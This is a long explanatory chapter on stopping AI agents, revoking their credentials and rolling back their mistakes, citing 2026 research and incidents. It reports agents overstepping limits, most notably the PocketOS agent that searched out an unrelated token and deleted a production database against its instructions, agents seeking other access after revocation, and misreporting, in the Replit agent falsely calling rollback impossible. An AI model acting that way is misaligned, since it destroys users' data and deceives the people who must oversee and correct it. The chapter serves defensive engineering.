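Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, measured how well software can detect whether something an agent read shaped a later action, such as writing a report. They built 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. The agent's reading shaped a later action in half of the scenarios and didn't in the other half. The scenarios simulate attacks, but false information in an invoice spreads through an agent's work in the same way as content from a malicious web page.

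FIDES, an existing tool, mainly checks whether a path leads from the source to the action. It flagged 214 scenarios and was right about 108 of them. That precision of 50.5% is roughly what random flagging would achieve when half the scenarios are real cases. FIDES also missed 92 of the 200 real cases, although 40 of those misses came from four frameworks on which it flagged nothing.

The researchers' own program, NeuroTaint, first checks the action for the source's words and then for the source's meaning. If it finds neither, a model judges whether the agent would have done the same thing with neutral text in place of the source. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. It added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, so the delay is unlikely to be the obstacle to using it. In ten of its 13 misses, agents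 had reworded the content or otherwise carried it forward only indirectly.

I expect lower scores in production. The same team built the program and the test, and they used a stricter similarity threshold for what they call "safe-control policies". If those were the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms, but companies couldn't do the same because they don't know in advance which reads are harmless.

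*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turns the neutral-text idea into a definition, in which a record is decision-critical if removing or changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the action the agent proposes. As with the reruns described earlier, one comparison proves little because a model's output varies. The test can also miss a falsehood that appears in two places. If the agent could find the wrong currency in both a supplier record and its own notes, removing only one would leave its action unchanged, so neither would count as decision-critical.

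How widely to mark depends on how difficult the check is. Comparing a cost with its invoice takes seconds, so the shop might as well recheck everything the agent entered that morning. Phoning a customer about a quote is more awkward, so the shop should have better evidence before doing it. The shop can also use the wide list to decide what to check and the narrow one to decide what to change.

### False entries in memory

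Many agents save notes for later runs. After the kettle invoice, the shop's agent might save "This supplier invoices in dollars." This note would be a seventh write, in a store that the database's log doesn't cover. Even if the staff corrected the cost, price and quote, the agent would still get the supplier's next invoice wrong. Following write 1 forward wouldn't lead them to the note, because the note came from the same misreading as write 1, not from write 1 itself, so it belongs in A₀ with the other wrong writes at the start of the search.

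Peng and colleagues measured how much harm one false record can do by giving a coding agent 150 tasks and changing a single record in its memory. The agent completed 80.7% of the tasks correctly and safely with the correct record, but only 38.7% with the false one. The share of tasks with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. In one of their examples, an outdated record lists a branch of code as unprotected, so the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history. Blocking that command would leave the record in place, where it could cause another attempt. The tasks centered on the changed record, so an ordinary false memory probably does less damage.

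The researchers also looked for the problem in 100 real coding sessions. A model flagged 60 chains of events in which old information seemed to have led to trouble. The researchers kept 40 after checking the cited turns and their order. They call these 40 chains "candidates" because they couldn't rerun the sessions to prove the cause.

There is little research on repairing agents' memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., June 2026) classified 435 works on agents' memory and other lasting state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving that state and 200 with writing it, but only 66 dealt with forgetting it and only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it took.

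The survey describes its counts as scoping estimates, not a census. Still, most of its search rounds looked specifically for work on rollback, deletion and similar topics, so a lack of searching is unlikely to explain the shortage. The count of 27 may even overstate what the field can do, because it includes systems that restore a stored fact and systems that offset a half-finished task, as well as the few that can undo an outside effect such as a payment.

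Summaries make it particularly hard to trace what an error in memory affected. To save space, many systems condense old entries, and the summary may repeat a false claim without naming the entry it came from. Ding and colleagues found that systems rarely re-examine such summaries when someone corrects the original. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, proposes storing every memory entry with its source, time, writer and evidence, and logging what used the result of each retrieval. With both records, investigators could trace reads through memory much as they do through a database.

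In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (August 2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues reported the kind of figures that the June survey had found missing. They planted false memories in 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support cases. Their program follows the recorded links forward from each false memory, then spares anything that also has a source outside the affected group. One such source is enough, even if it supports only part of the content, so a travel plan with a correct destination and a false budget could survive.

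The program corrected the failed answer in 85.3% of cases and kept all the good memories, using an average of 5.7 model calls. When the researchers switched off the sparing rule and treated everything downstream as wrong, it corrected 88.0%, kept 98.6% of the good memories and used 6.5 calls. Marking everything added few calls and lost few good memories here, but the cases were small, and the downstream set could be far larger in a business with months of linked records.

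When the researchers repeated the last request on a fresh agent with the repaired memory, the failure came back in 26.6% of the corrected cases. The rate was 26.5% without the lenient sparing rule, so that rule wasn't the main reason. Replaying every step of the run that could be replayed lowered the rate to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case. Outdated records caused most of these recurrences, with a recurrence rate of 78.1%.

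Wang, Yu and colleagues also assumed that the agent logs every link, and they told the program which memories were false. At the shop, someone would first have to find the note about dollars.

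## Stopping the agent and revoking its access

An error's effects are much easier to trace once the agent has stopped adding to them. Stopping an agent may take more than one action, because its loop, the commands it has already sent and the credentials it holds are usually in different places, and a control that reaches one may miss the others.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

When the shop's buyer notices a kettle entered at £15, the staff can intervene in several ways.

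| Action | What it does | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the run | The harness stops calling the model | Background scripts; sub-agents with loops of their own |
| Ending the process | The operating system closes the harness | Jobs in another system's queue; scheduled tasks; a supervisor program that restarts the agent |
| Revoking credentials | Services reject new requests that use them | Work on local files; connections already open; other keys the agent found or created |
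| Narrowing permissions | Services reject some kinds of action | Everything the account may still do |
| Quarantining the affected systems | Nobody, or only a few named people, can change them | The agent's work in every other system it can reach |

Pausing an agent does not stop a script it has already started, because the script runs without the model. In July 2026, the director of a volunteer project at the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear an application's cache. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026), a quoting error turned the agent's command into one that deleted everything it could reach, and it ran in the background for about four minutes. The agent detected the problem and tried to kill the process, but a safety classifier blocked it twice, apparently because it classed killing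 a running job as interference. The deletion ended when the director shut down the Linux environment by hand.

Some details of that description are doubtful. The CyberSec Guru attributes the damage partly to elevated privileges, yet the command it printed switches to the web server's account, which normally has few privileges. But if the sequence of events is right, pausing the agent would have left the deletion running. A stop control also has to work from outside the agent, where the agent's own safety filter can't block it.

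Ending the agent's process usually stops its scripts on the same machine, if the operator also ends the child processes. It doesn't stop work already running on other systems. A mail service will keep sending the 500 messages in its queue, and a sub-agent on a provider's servers will keep working on its task. If the agent set up a nightly import, the scheduler will run the import again that night with whatever credential the agent stored there.

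Stopping an agent's process does not disable its keys, so a key left in a settings file will still work for the next program that reads it. Revoking the key at the service that issued it disables every copy. An agent with enough permissions can also create new keys, so staff should list any that appeared during the run. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so after changing the password, an administrator still has to close the agent's open connection.

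It is safer to end the agent's loop first and revoke its access immediately afterwards, unless nobody knows where the loop is running. If staff revoke a credential while the agent is still running, its next request fails, and the agent may look for another way in, as in the database trials by Kaya and colleagues. Saving the trace before closing anything takes little time and preserves the evidence.

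### How revocation reaches a service

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act in an online service without the user's password. An authorization server gives the program an access token, which the program attaches to each request. The server often also supplies a refresh token, which lasts longer and serves only to obtain new access tokens.

RFC 7009, the internet standard for revoking OAuth tokens, sets out the following procedure:

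1. The program sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address and identifies itself.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to that program.
3. The server marks the token invalid. If it is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, provided it can revoke access tokens at all. The standard requires support only for refresh tokens.
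4. The server replies with a success code.

The server returns a success code even for a token it doesn't recognize, so someone who pastes in the wrong token gets no warning. A better test is to make a harmless request with the revoked token and see whether the service rejects it. The standard is also designed for programs that revoke their own tokens, so a security team cutting off an agent usually has to use the provider's administration page.

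The authorization server now treats the token as invalid, but the shop's accounting service may still accept it, depending on the kind of token. Some access tokens are random strings that mean nothing by themselves, so the service checks with the authorization server whether the token is still active. The agent's next request then fails, unless the service reuses the result of an earlier check to save time.

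Other access tokens are signed documents that list the account, its permissions and an expiry time. The accounting service checks the signature with a key it already has, without contacting the authorization server. This is fast and works even while the authorization server is down. But the service keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless it also checks a list of revoked tokens or is notified of the revocation. Narrowing the agent's permissions is delayed in the same way, because the old permissions are written into the token.

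Delegation creates more tokens for the staff to find. If the shop's agent passes the invoices to a sub-agent, it can exchange its token for a new one under RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange. The new token names both the person the agent works for and the sub-agent. The standard does not link the two tokens after the exchange, so revoking the first may leave the second working. The staff have to find and revoke each derived token or wait for it to expire.

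The OpenID Foundation's shared-signals standards let a login provider that ends a session send a signed "session revoked" message to every service that has subscribed. The provider can push the message or let the service collect it. The accounting service can then reject the agent's token before it expires. Both sides must support the standards, and the receiving service decides how to respond. A service that collects messages every two minutes may receive them up to two minutes late.

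None of this helps much with a plain API key with no expiry date. Someone has to find the key in the provider's settings and delete it, which requires knowing that the agent had it.

### A 60-minute token and a 5-minute token

If a service accepts signed access tokens without checking whether they have been revoked, an agent can keep working after someone cuts it off until its token expires. Suppose an agent makes one wrong change every two seconds, and staff revoke its refresh token at a random point in the access token's life.

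| | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time the token still works | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average time it still works | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Wrong changes in the longest case | 1,800 | 150 |
| Wrong changes on average | 900 | 75 |
| New tokens needed per day | 24 | 288 |

The shorter lifetime cuts the damage after revocation by a factor of 12, but it does not reduce the damage done before. If nobody notices the problem for four hours, the agent has already made 7,200 wrong changes, so the average total falls only from 8,100 to 7,275, or about 10%.

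Short token lifetimes also have drawbacks. An agent with 5-minute tokens has to obtain them 12 times as often as one with 60-minute tokens, and an outage at the authorization server stops every healthy agent within five minutes. Services also often accept a token for a short time after it expires, to allow for differences between clocks. A two-minute allowance extends the life of a 5-minute token by 40%, compared with about 3% for a 60-minute token. If staff forget to revoke the refresh token, the agent can still obtain a new access token every five minutes.

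### Damage as rate times delay

The arithmetic in that example works for other agents as well. A rough estimate of the damage D is

D ≈ r × t

where r is the rate of wrong actions and t is the time from the first wrong action until no more take effect. The delay t includes the time to notice the problem, the time to decide to stop the agent and the time for the stop to work. Token lifetimes affect only the last of these.

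A case from September 2026 shows how little time there may be to stop an agent. A developer described it first-hand in a Reddit post that has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest report of the post in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first.

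The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script did not delete the junctions, but it followed them into the live project and deleted files there. It logged 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy, and the developer believed that the other 48,218 were live files. Nobody has independently confirmed the figures.

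On those figures, the script deleted about 468 live files per second. If someone had noticed and stopped it after 30 seconds, roughly 14,000 files would already have been deleted, assuming a steady rate. Keeping the loss below 1,000 would have required stopping the script within about two seconds, which no person could do. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

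Revoking a token would not have helped, however quickly it was done, because the script worked on local files with the developer's own account. Even a 5-minute token would have outlasted the script by more than three minutes. Limiting which folders the agent could write to might have helped. Antipov notes that Claude Code has a sandbox for this but that the built-in version doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

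The estimate also counts all files equally, but losing a few files from the folder that held the project's local Git history may have mattered more than losing thousands of others. Git is a version-control system, and it could have undone the deletions if the script hadn't damaged that folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

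### Testing a kill switch

A kill switch is a control meant to stop an agent at once. Companies can measure how long theirs takes before they need it. Leach (2026) writes in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* that several chief information security officers tested their kill switches and found that certain AI services could not stop immediately. They had to take a series of isolation steps before they could be confident that a service had ended. Leach is chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, and Rubrik, which sells the "rewind" feature, contributed to the article.

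This is evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is, because Leach doesn't give the number of companies or describe the services. Queued jobs, separate sub-agents and tokens that remain valid would each produce this result.

A useful test therefore has to include background scripts, sub-agents and queued messages. The shop could run its agent in a copy of its systems, have it create all three, press the switch, and record the time until the last change appears in any affected system. Timing only how long the agent's window takes to close could be misleading, because the window may close in one second while changes continue for another 40 minutes.

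Leach also recommends deciding in advance who may use the switch, what it stops, how the business will manage without the agent and what evidence people need before restarting it. Waiting for someone who may use the switch can account for most of the delay. If only two engineers may stop the shop's agent and both are asleep, the decision could take several hours, and shortening a token's lifetime from 60 minutes to five would barely reduce the total delay.

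### PocketOS

No kill switch would have been fast enough to stop the coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24. PocketOS founder Jer Crane and the hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts, which agree on the command that the agent ran but differ on some of the circumstances.

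In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent decided to fix the credential mismatch in staging by deleting a storage volume, and it searched for a token until it found the one in the unrelated file. It then deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request to Railway.

The instructions for the project and for Cursor prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked, but it ran one anyway. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be right, but an explanation an agent writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted.

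PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains for its services. Crane writes that nothing warned the company that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a project, and customers could limit a project token to a single environment. It also offered OAuth for outside applications. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

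Both descriptions could be largely true. The account, workspace and project levels limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token restricted to staging should not have been able to delete a production volume. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live service, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete production data. Abdelwahab doesn't describe a token that could only change domains.

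The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume. According to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume, and Railway's *Backups* page includes the caveat that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion extended to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who had not set up backups themselves.

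Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping car-rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 message in which Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab also states that PocketOS has all its data back. Reports of permanent loss, such as the one by Halamish and Tokarev, probably rest on Crane's first post, written before the recovery.

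PocketOS couldn't have counted on that outcome. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Only deletions made through the dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. An agent using the API therefore had less protection than a person using the dashboard, although the agent was more likely to act before anyone could check.

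The rate-times-delay estimate doesn't work here, because the agent did all the damage in one action. Stopping it after one second instead of nine would have made no difference. Railway's main change was to delay deletions made through the API by 48 hours, and it now also delays deleting backups. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so with that delay in place PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion and lost perhaps an hour of service.

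Railway also recommends that agents connect through its server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens for the workspaces and projects a user selects. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use. It can also bypass the server if it finds an old token on the disk, as this one did. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue therefore goes too far.

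### The cost of revoking too much

Revoking an agent's credential can disrupt other programs that use it. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports that nearly two-thirds of companies' agent fleets share credentials. Suppose the shop's checkout, which takes 120 orders an hour, also uses the "shop-service" account. Replacing the credential everywhere would take half an hour and could lose 60 orders. If the agent is entering one wrong cost a minute, leaving it running for that half hour would create 30 entries to correct, which may well do less harm than losing 60 orders. If it is deleting customer records, the shop should revoke the account at once and accept the lost orders.

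A better option here is for the shop to withdraw only the account's permission to change costs. This would stop the agent's mistakes and leave everything else running, because the pricing job only reads costs and the checkout doesn't change them. The staff can do this quickly only if they already know which permissions each program on the account needs.

If each agent had a separate identity, they wouldn't have to work that out in an emergency. They could disable the agent's account without affecting the checkout. If ten runs of the same agent share that identity, disabling it stops all ten, so a short-lived credential for each run is more precise. Separate identities add administrative work, because each one needs an owner and a set of permissions, and Leach puts the ratio of non-human identities to human ones at 82 to 1 or higher in most enterprises. They also don't contain an agent that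 can reach broader credentials. Even with a narrow account, PocketOS's agent could have used the token in the unrelated file.

Requiring a person's approval, by contrast, delays a destructive action until someone has looked at it. At PocketOS, anyone who read a request to delete a volume to fix a login problem would probably have found it odd. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as those sent by text message or email.

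Approval works less well when the danger isn't visible in the command. The Mythic Society's command appeared to clear cache folders, and the script in the 48,000-file case appeared to delete an old copy. A busy developer might have approved both. A preview of the files to be deleted would have been far more useful, since tens of thousands of live files in a list are hard to miss.

Frequent approval requests also wear people down. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each answer takes 30 seconds, someone spends an hour and 40 minutes answering and will soon stop reading the requests. The shop would do better to let the agent correct a cost without asking, since that is easy to reverse, and require approval for deletions, payments and changes to permissions.

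## Restoring an earlier state

Once the agent has stopped, the simplest repair is to return the damaged system to a state saved before the error. This works without a complete list of what the error affected, because a rollback replaces everything it covers. The company also loses any correct work done there since the save.

### What each kind of restore covers

A snapshot preserves a disk or storage volume as it was at one moment. Most storage systems keep the old contents of a block when a program overwrites it instead of copying the whole disk, so a snapshot takes seconds and needs little space at first. A snapshot stored in the volume it protects is lost with that volume, as PocketOS's visible backups were.

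Point-in-time recovery returns a database to a moment the administrator chooses, using full copies of the database and a log of every change. The software loads the last full copy made before that moment, then repeats the logged changes up to it. The administrator usually restores to a new server, which leaves the damaged database intact for the investigation. The log also contains the agent's mistakes, so the administrator has to know roughly when they began.

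File version history keeps the old version of a file for a set period after someone overwrites or deletes it. Restoring that version leaves every other file unchanged, which is convenient but can create a mismatch. For example, if staff built a catalog from Thursday's price list, restoring Monday's list can leave the two with different prices.

An agent checkpoint saves the state of a run, including the messages the model has read and its position in the task. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, uses checkpoints for recovery and for branching into alternative runs, according to *MatOS* (2026). Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo changes to the company's database, and it may not repair the run either. It would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied.

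| Method | What it restores | What it leaves alone | Later work it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A whole disk or volume | Other volumes, outside services | Everything written to the volume since |
| Point-in-time recovery | A whole database | Files, other databases, outside services | Every later change to the database |
| File version history | One file or folder | All other files | Later edits to that file or folder |
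| Agent checkpoint | The run's messages and position, sometimes its working files | Live databases, outside services | The agent's later steps, including useful discoveries |

Suppose the shop's agent enters its first wrong cost at 9:14 on Monday, and the buyer notices at 10:00 on Thursday. If the shop takes hourly snapshots and keeps them for 48 hours, the oldest snapshot is from Tuesday morning and already contains the error. A nightly backup from 00:00 on Monday is clean, but restoring it discards 82 hours of work. Point-in-time recovery to 9:13 on Monday discards just under 73 hours, about nine fewer, but noticing the error on Monday afternoon would have saved nearly three days of work.

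### The agent's context and its environment

An agent's mistake can leave traces in its context and in its environment, the files and systems the agent changes. Restoring only one leaves the agent with a context that doesn't match its environment.

If the shop restores only the database, the kettle's cost is right again, but the agent's context may still contain the assumption that the supplier invoices in dollars. The agent will probably enter £15 again. If the shop restores only the context, the £15 stays in the database while the agent's messages show that it hasn't processed the invoice yet. The agent may then add a duplicate entry or base later work on a cost it has no record of entering.

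*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery program that restores an agent's files and messages together. The program records every model call and tool call, and after each one it saves the agent's working folder to a Git repository outside that folder. An agent that is stuck can request a list of up to 80 checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The program then ends the run, returns the files and messages to the chosen checkpoint, adds the note and starts a new process from there.

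When the agent returns to a checkpoint at step 10, the earlier steps come from the log and don't run again, so an email sent at step 3 doesn't go out twice. An email sent at step 15 has also reached its recipient, but the restored messages don't include it. Unless the note mentions that email, the agent may send it again, and it may repeat a payment for the same reason.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services, and it leaves files that hold secrets unchanged. If the working folder is a Git repository, the agent's commits remain in its history after the restore.

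### How much rewinding helped

Zhuang and colleagues tested the program on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements that the agent can't see in full. When the agent submits its work, a checking program reports the first requirement the work fails. A run ends in failure after five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement.

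The researchers compared four strategies. An agent could continue from where it was, start over with notes on its earlier attempts, continue while a second model blocked actions it judged unsafe, or use AgentRewind.

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
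| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why a partial rewind can work better than either continuing or starting over. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images, then catalog a set of files without changing six deliberately malformed ones. In one run, the agent repaired the library but started the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It continued from there and later created new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and the run ended with nine of ten requirements met. In another run, starting over restored the original files each time but discarded the finished repairs, and after 26 restarts the agent had met eight requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, went back to the step just before the catalog program ran, and met all ten.

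The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established benchmark of 89 tasks, where AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over. The team designed MettleBench around long chains of connected requirements, where going back is especially useful, so the Terminal-Bench results may be a better guide to ordinary tasks.

Rewinding also didn't rescue most runs that were already stuck. Starting from 50 failed endpoints, agents with AgentRewind finished 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that continued without rewinding. A checking program told both groups what was still wrong. The shop's agent would receive no such message about a kettle priced at £15, so it would have no reason to rewind.

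The researchers then removed parts of AgentRewind one at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| What happened at each rewind | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Context and files restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note added, context kept | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Context and files restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Context restored and note added, files left as they were | 43.9% |

Restoring only the context did much worse than never rewinding. The agent went back to messages that described the old files, but the files still contained the changes from the abandoned attempt. Restoring only the files did slightly better than never rewinding, perhaps because an agent can reread its files and see that they have changed.

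The result without a note was probably poor because the researchers ran the model at temperature zero, a setting that makes it nearly always give the same output for the same input. An agent restored to the same state with the same messages will therefore tend to repeat its choice. In production, output usually varies more, so the agent might sometimes choose differently by chance.

### When to go back, and how far

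AgentRewind relies on the agent to recognize that it is stuck. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, a paper from September 2026, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) add a reviewer, which is the same model called separately to judge whether the run is still making progress. The reviewer steps in when the agent asks for a rollback, and also after a number of steps L, which depends on how urgent the last review judged the situation to be:

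L = Lₘᵢₙ + (1 − ρ)(Lₘₐₓ − Lₘᵢₙ)

Here ρ is the urgency, from 0 to 1. With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, a run that looks healthy (ρ = 0) continues for 8 steps before the next review, and one with an urgency of 0.8 continues for about 5.

If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the model first identifies the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure. It then looks for the latest checkpoint in that stretch at which the obstacle is absent, so that the rollback removes the obstacle and discards as little good work as possible. The model chooses from summaries of the checkpoints, so it can pick the wrong one.

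Yu and colleagues tested the method, which they call RIR, with three models on tasks in a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory, and on research questions that require web searches and files. They compared it with five other methods, including Reflexion, which keeps written lessons between attempts but restores nothing within an attempt, and GA-Rollback, which restores earlier states.

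| Model | No recovery method | Best of the five other methods | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% (Reflexion) | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 62.9% (no recovery method) | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% (Reflexion) | 76.5% |

These are average success rates across the three benchmarks. RIR had the best score in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. With the strongest model, Reflexion did slightly better on the research questions, where agents had only 24 steps, which left little room to try again.

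More rollbacks didn't mean better results. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback averaged 47.7%, well below the same model's average with no recovery method. In the science laboratory, it rolled back about 2.9 times per task, compared with 0.9 for RIR. Each rollback uses up steps, and an unnecessary one can make the agent abandon an approach that would have worked.

In the same laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 completed 70.5% of the tasks with notes alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. The smaller Qwen3-14B gained much less from combining them, completing 34.0% with notes, 35.4% with rollback and 36.7% with both. The model has to diagnose its own failures, so a weak one may choose the wrong checkpoint or write a poor note. All of these test environments can also return exactly to an earlier state, but a business with customers and suppliers cannot.

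### What the agent should remember

After a rollback, the agent needs to retain what it learned without treating the abandoned attempt as its present situation. Suppose it found a key in a desk, picked it up and then went back to a point before it had the key. It is still true that the key is in the desk, but the agent no longer has it.

RIR therefore keeps four kinds of notes outside the checkpoints: the goal, lasting facts about the environment, the milestones of earlier attempts, and an analysis of why the latest attempt failed. The agent's current situation comes from the restored checkpoint. In one household task, the agent was supposed to put a soap bottle on the toilet but put a spray bottle there. After the rollback, the spray bottle was back in its cabinet, and the notes still listed what the agent had seen in the cabinets it had searched. The agent then went to the countertop, which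 it hadn't tried, and found the soap bottle.

A false note can undo the benefit of a good rollback. In another task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and because it could hold only one object, every later attempt to pick up an object failed with the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer blamed the sink and the objects, and the first two rollbacks returned the agent to a point where it was still holding the towel. The fourth rollback went back far enough that its hand was empty. But by then the notes described the cloth as impossible to pick up, and the agent took the towel again. It used all 100 of its steps without finishing the task.

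A better note would have recorded that the agent tried to take the cloth while holding a towel, and that nothing happened. This would leave open whether the towel was the problem. Keeping the failed command and its result is safer than keeping only a general rule that a model inferred from them.

Accurate notes can also fail to help. In a third task, the recipe called for mixing paper with red paint. The agent tried 39 times to look at or pick up the paper under different names, and after each failure the notes advised it to find the correct name or method. It returned to an earlier state 14 times and never tried to mix anything. Yu and colleagues chose these failures as illustrations and gave the runs extra steps, so they don't show how often such loops occur.

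For a business, the notes should also list every effect that the rollback did not undo, such as messages sent and orders placed. Staff can find these in the trace.

### Undoing a batch of actions

An agent that operates live servers can't save a copy of the whole service before every command. STRATUS, a 2025 multi-agent system that repairs faults in cloud services, reverses its own actions instead. It keeps its actions in a stack, and an undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

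Suppose the agent adds two servers and then sends customers' traffic to them. The undo agent has to move the traffic back before it removes the servers, because otherwise customers' requests would go to machines that no longer exist.

STRATUS decides whether to keep a batch of actions by comparing how severe the service's problems are before and after it. If the severity hasn't risen, STRATUS commits (keeps) the changes. If it has risen, STRATUS aborts, and the undo agent works back through the stack. For example, suppose severity is measured by the number of active alerts, and the service has seven before the servers are added. If it has five afterwards, STRATUS keeps the change, but if it has nine, the undo agent reverses it and the repair agent can try something else from the original state.

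This rule, called transactional no-regression, prevents a failed repair from making the measured problem worse. Mistakes outside the measure can still get through. For example, a kettle wrongly priced at £22.50 sets off no alert, so a rule based on alerts would commit the price. The comparison can also mislead if someone else changes the service during the batch, because their change may raise or lower the severity. Every action also needs a working reversal, and a deletion can be reversed only if someone kept a copy.

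*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, likens the property to a rollback mechanism. It finds that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. Good results in those settings are encouraging, but they don't show how the undo agent would perform on a busy service that several teams are changing at once.

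### Recovery products for sale

The established backup companies Rubrik, Cohesity and Commvault market products for recovering from agents' mistakes. So far, the only evidence of what these products can restore comes from the vendors' own descriptions. Rubrik's Rishi concedes that effects outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. The success rates for AgentRewind and RIR are not evidence of how well these products work, because the researchers tested their own software on benchmark tasks.

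A buyer can test a recovery product in a copy of the company's systems. An agent makes 100 changes, 10 of them deliberately wrong, while staff make ordinary changes to the same records. The buyer then runs the recovery, times it, and counts the wrong changes that remain and the correct ones that have disappeared. A product that restores the entire database to an earlier point will remove all 10 errors, but it may also remove the other 90 changes and the staff's work.

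It also helps to ask the vendor for a list of what the product doesn't restore. Zhuang and colleagues published one for AgentRewind that is detailed enough to include empty folders and file permissions. A vendor that can't provide a similar list may not know what its product misses.

### What makes a restore point usable

A restore point has to predate the error's origin and cover all the state that must be consistent after the restore, including the agent's context if the agent will resume. It has to survive anything the agent could do and work when someone tries to restore from it, and people need to know it exists. Three reported losses from 2025 and 2026 provide tests of these conditions outside the laboratory.

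In the Replit case of July 2025, the rollback worked, although the agent had told Jason Lemkin it was impossible. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started to rebuild the data by hand, a later rollback of the whole database would have erased the rebuilt records. PocketOS had a similar problem when it resumed work from a three-month-old backup before its host recovered the newer data.

The remedy is to write down in advance which restore points each system has, how far back they go and who can use them. Staff can then check with the platform directly. They also need to check when an agent reports that everything is recoverable.

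In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers, and it deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his entire current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Dropbox normally copies a deletion to every synchronized device, so synchronization alone would have spread the loss. But it also keeps deleted files on its own servers for a limited time, which gave him a restore point.

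The agent deleted the files but evidently not the retained copies. Whether an agent can delete the copies matters more than how many there are. If this agent had also been able to permanently delete files from the Dropbox account, the same mistake could have destroyed both the files and the copies.

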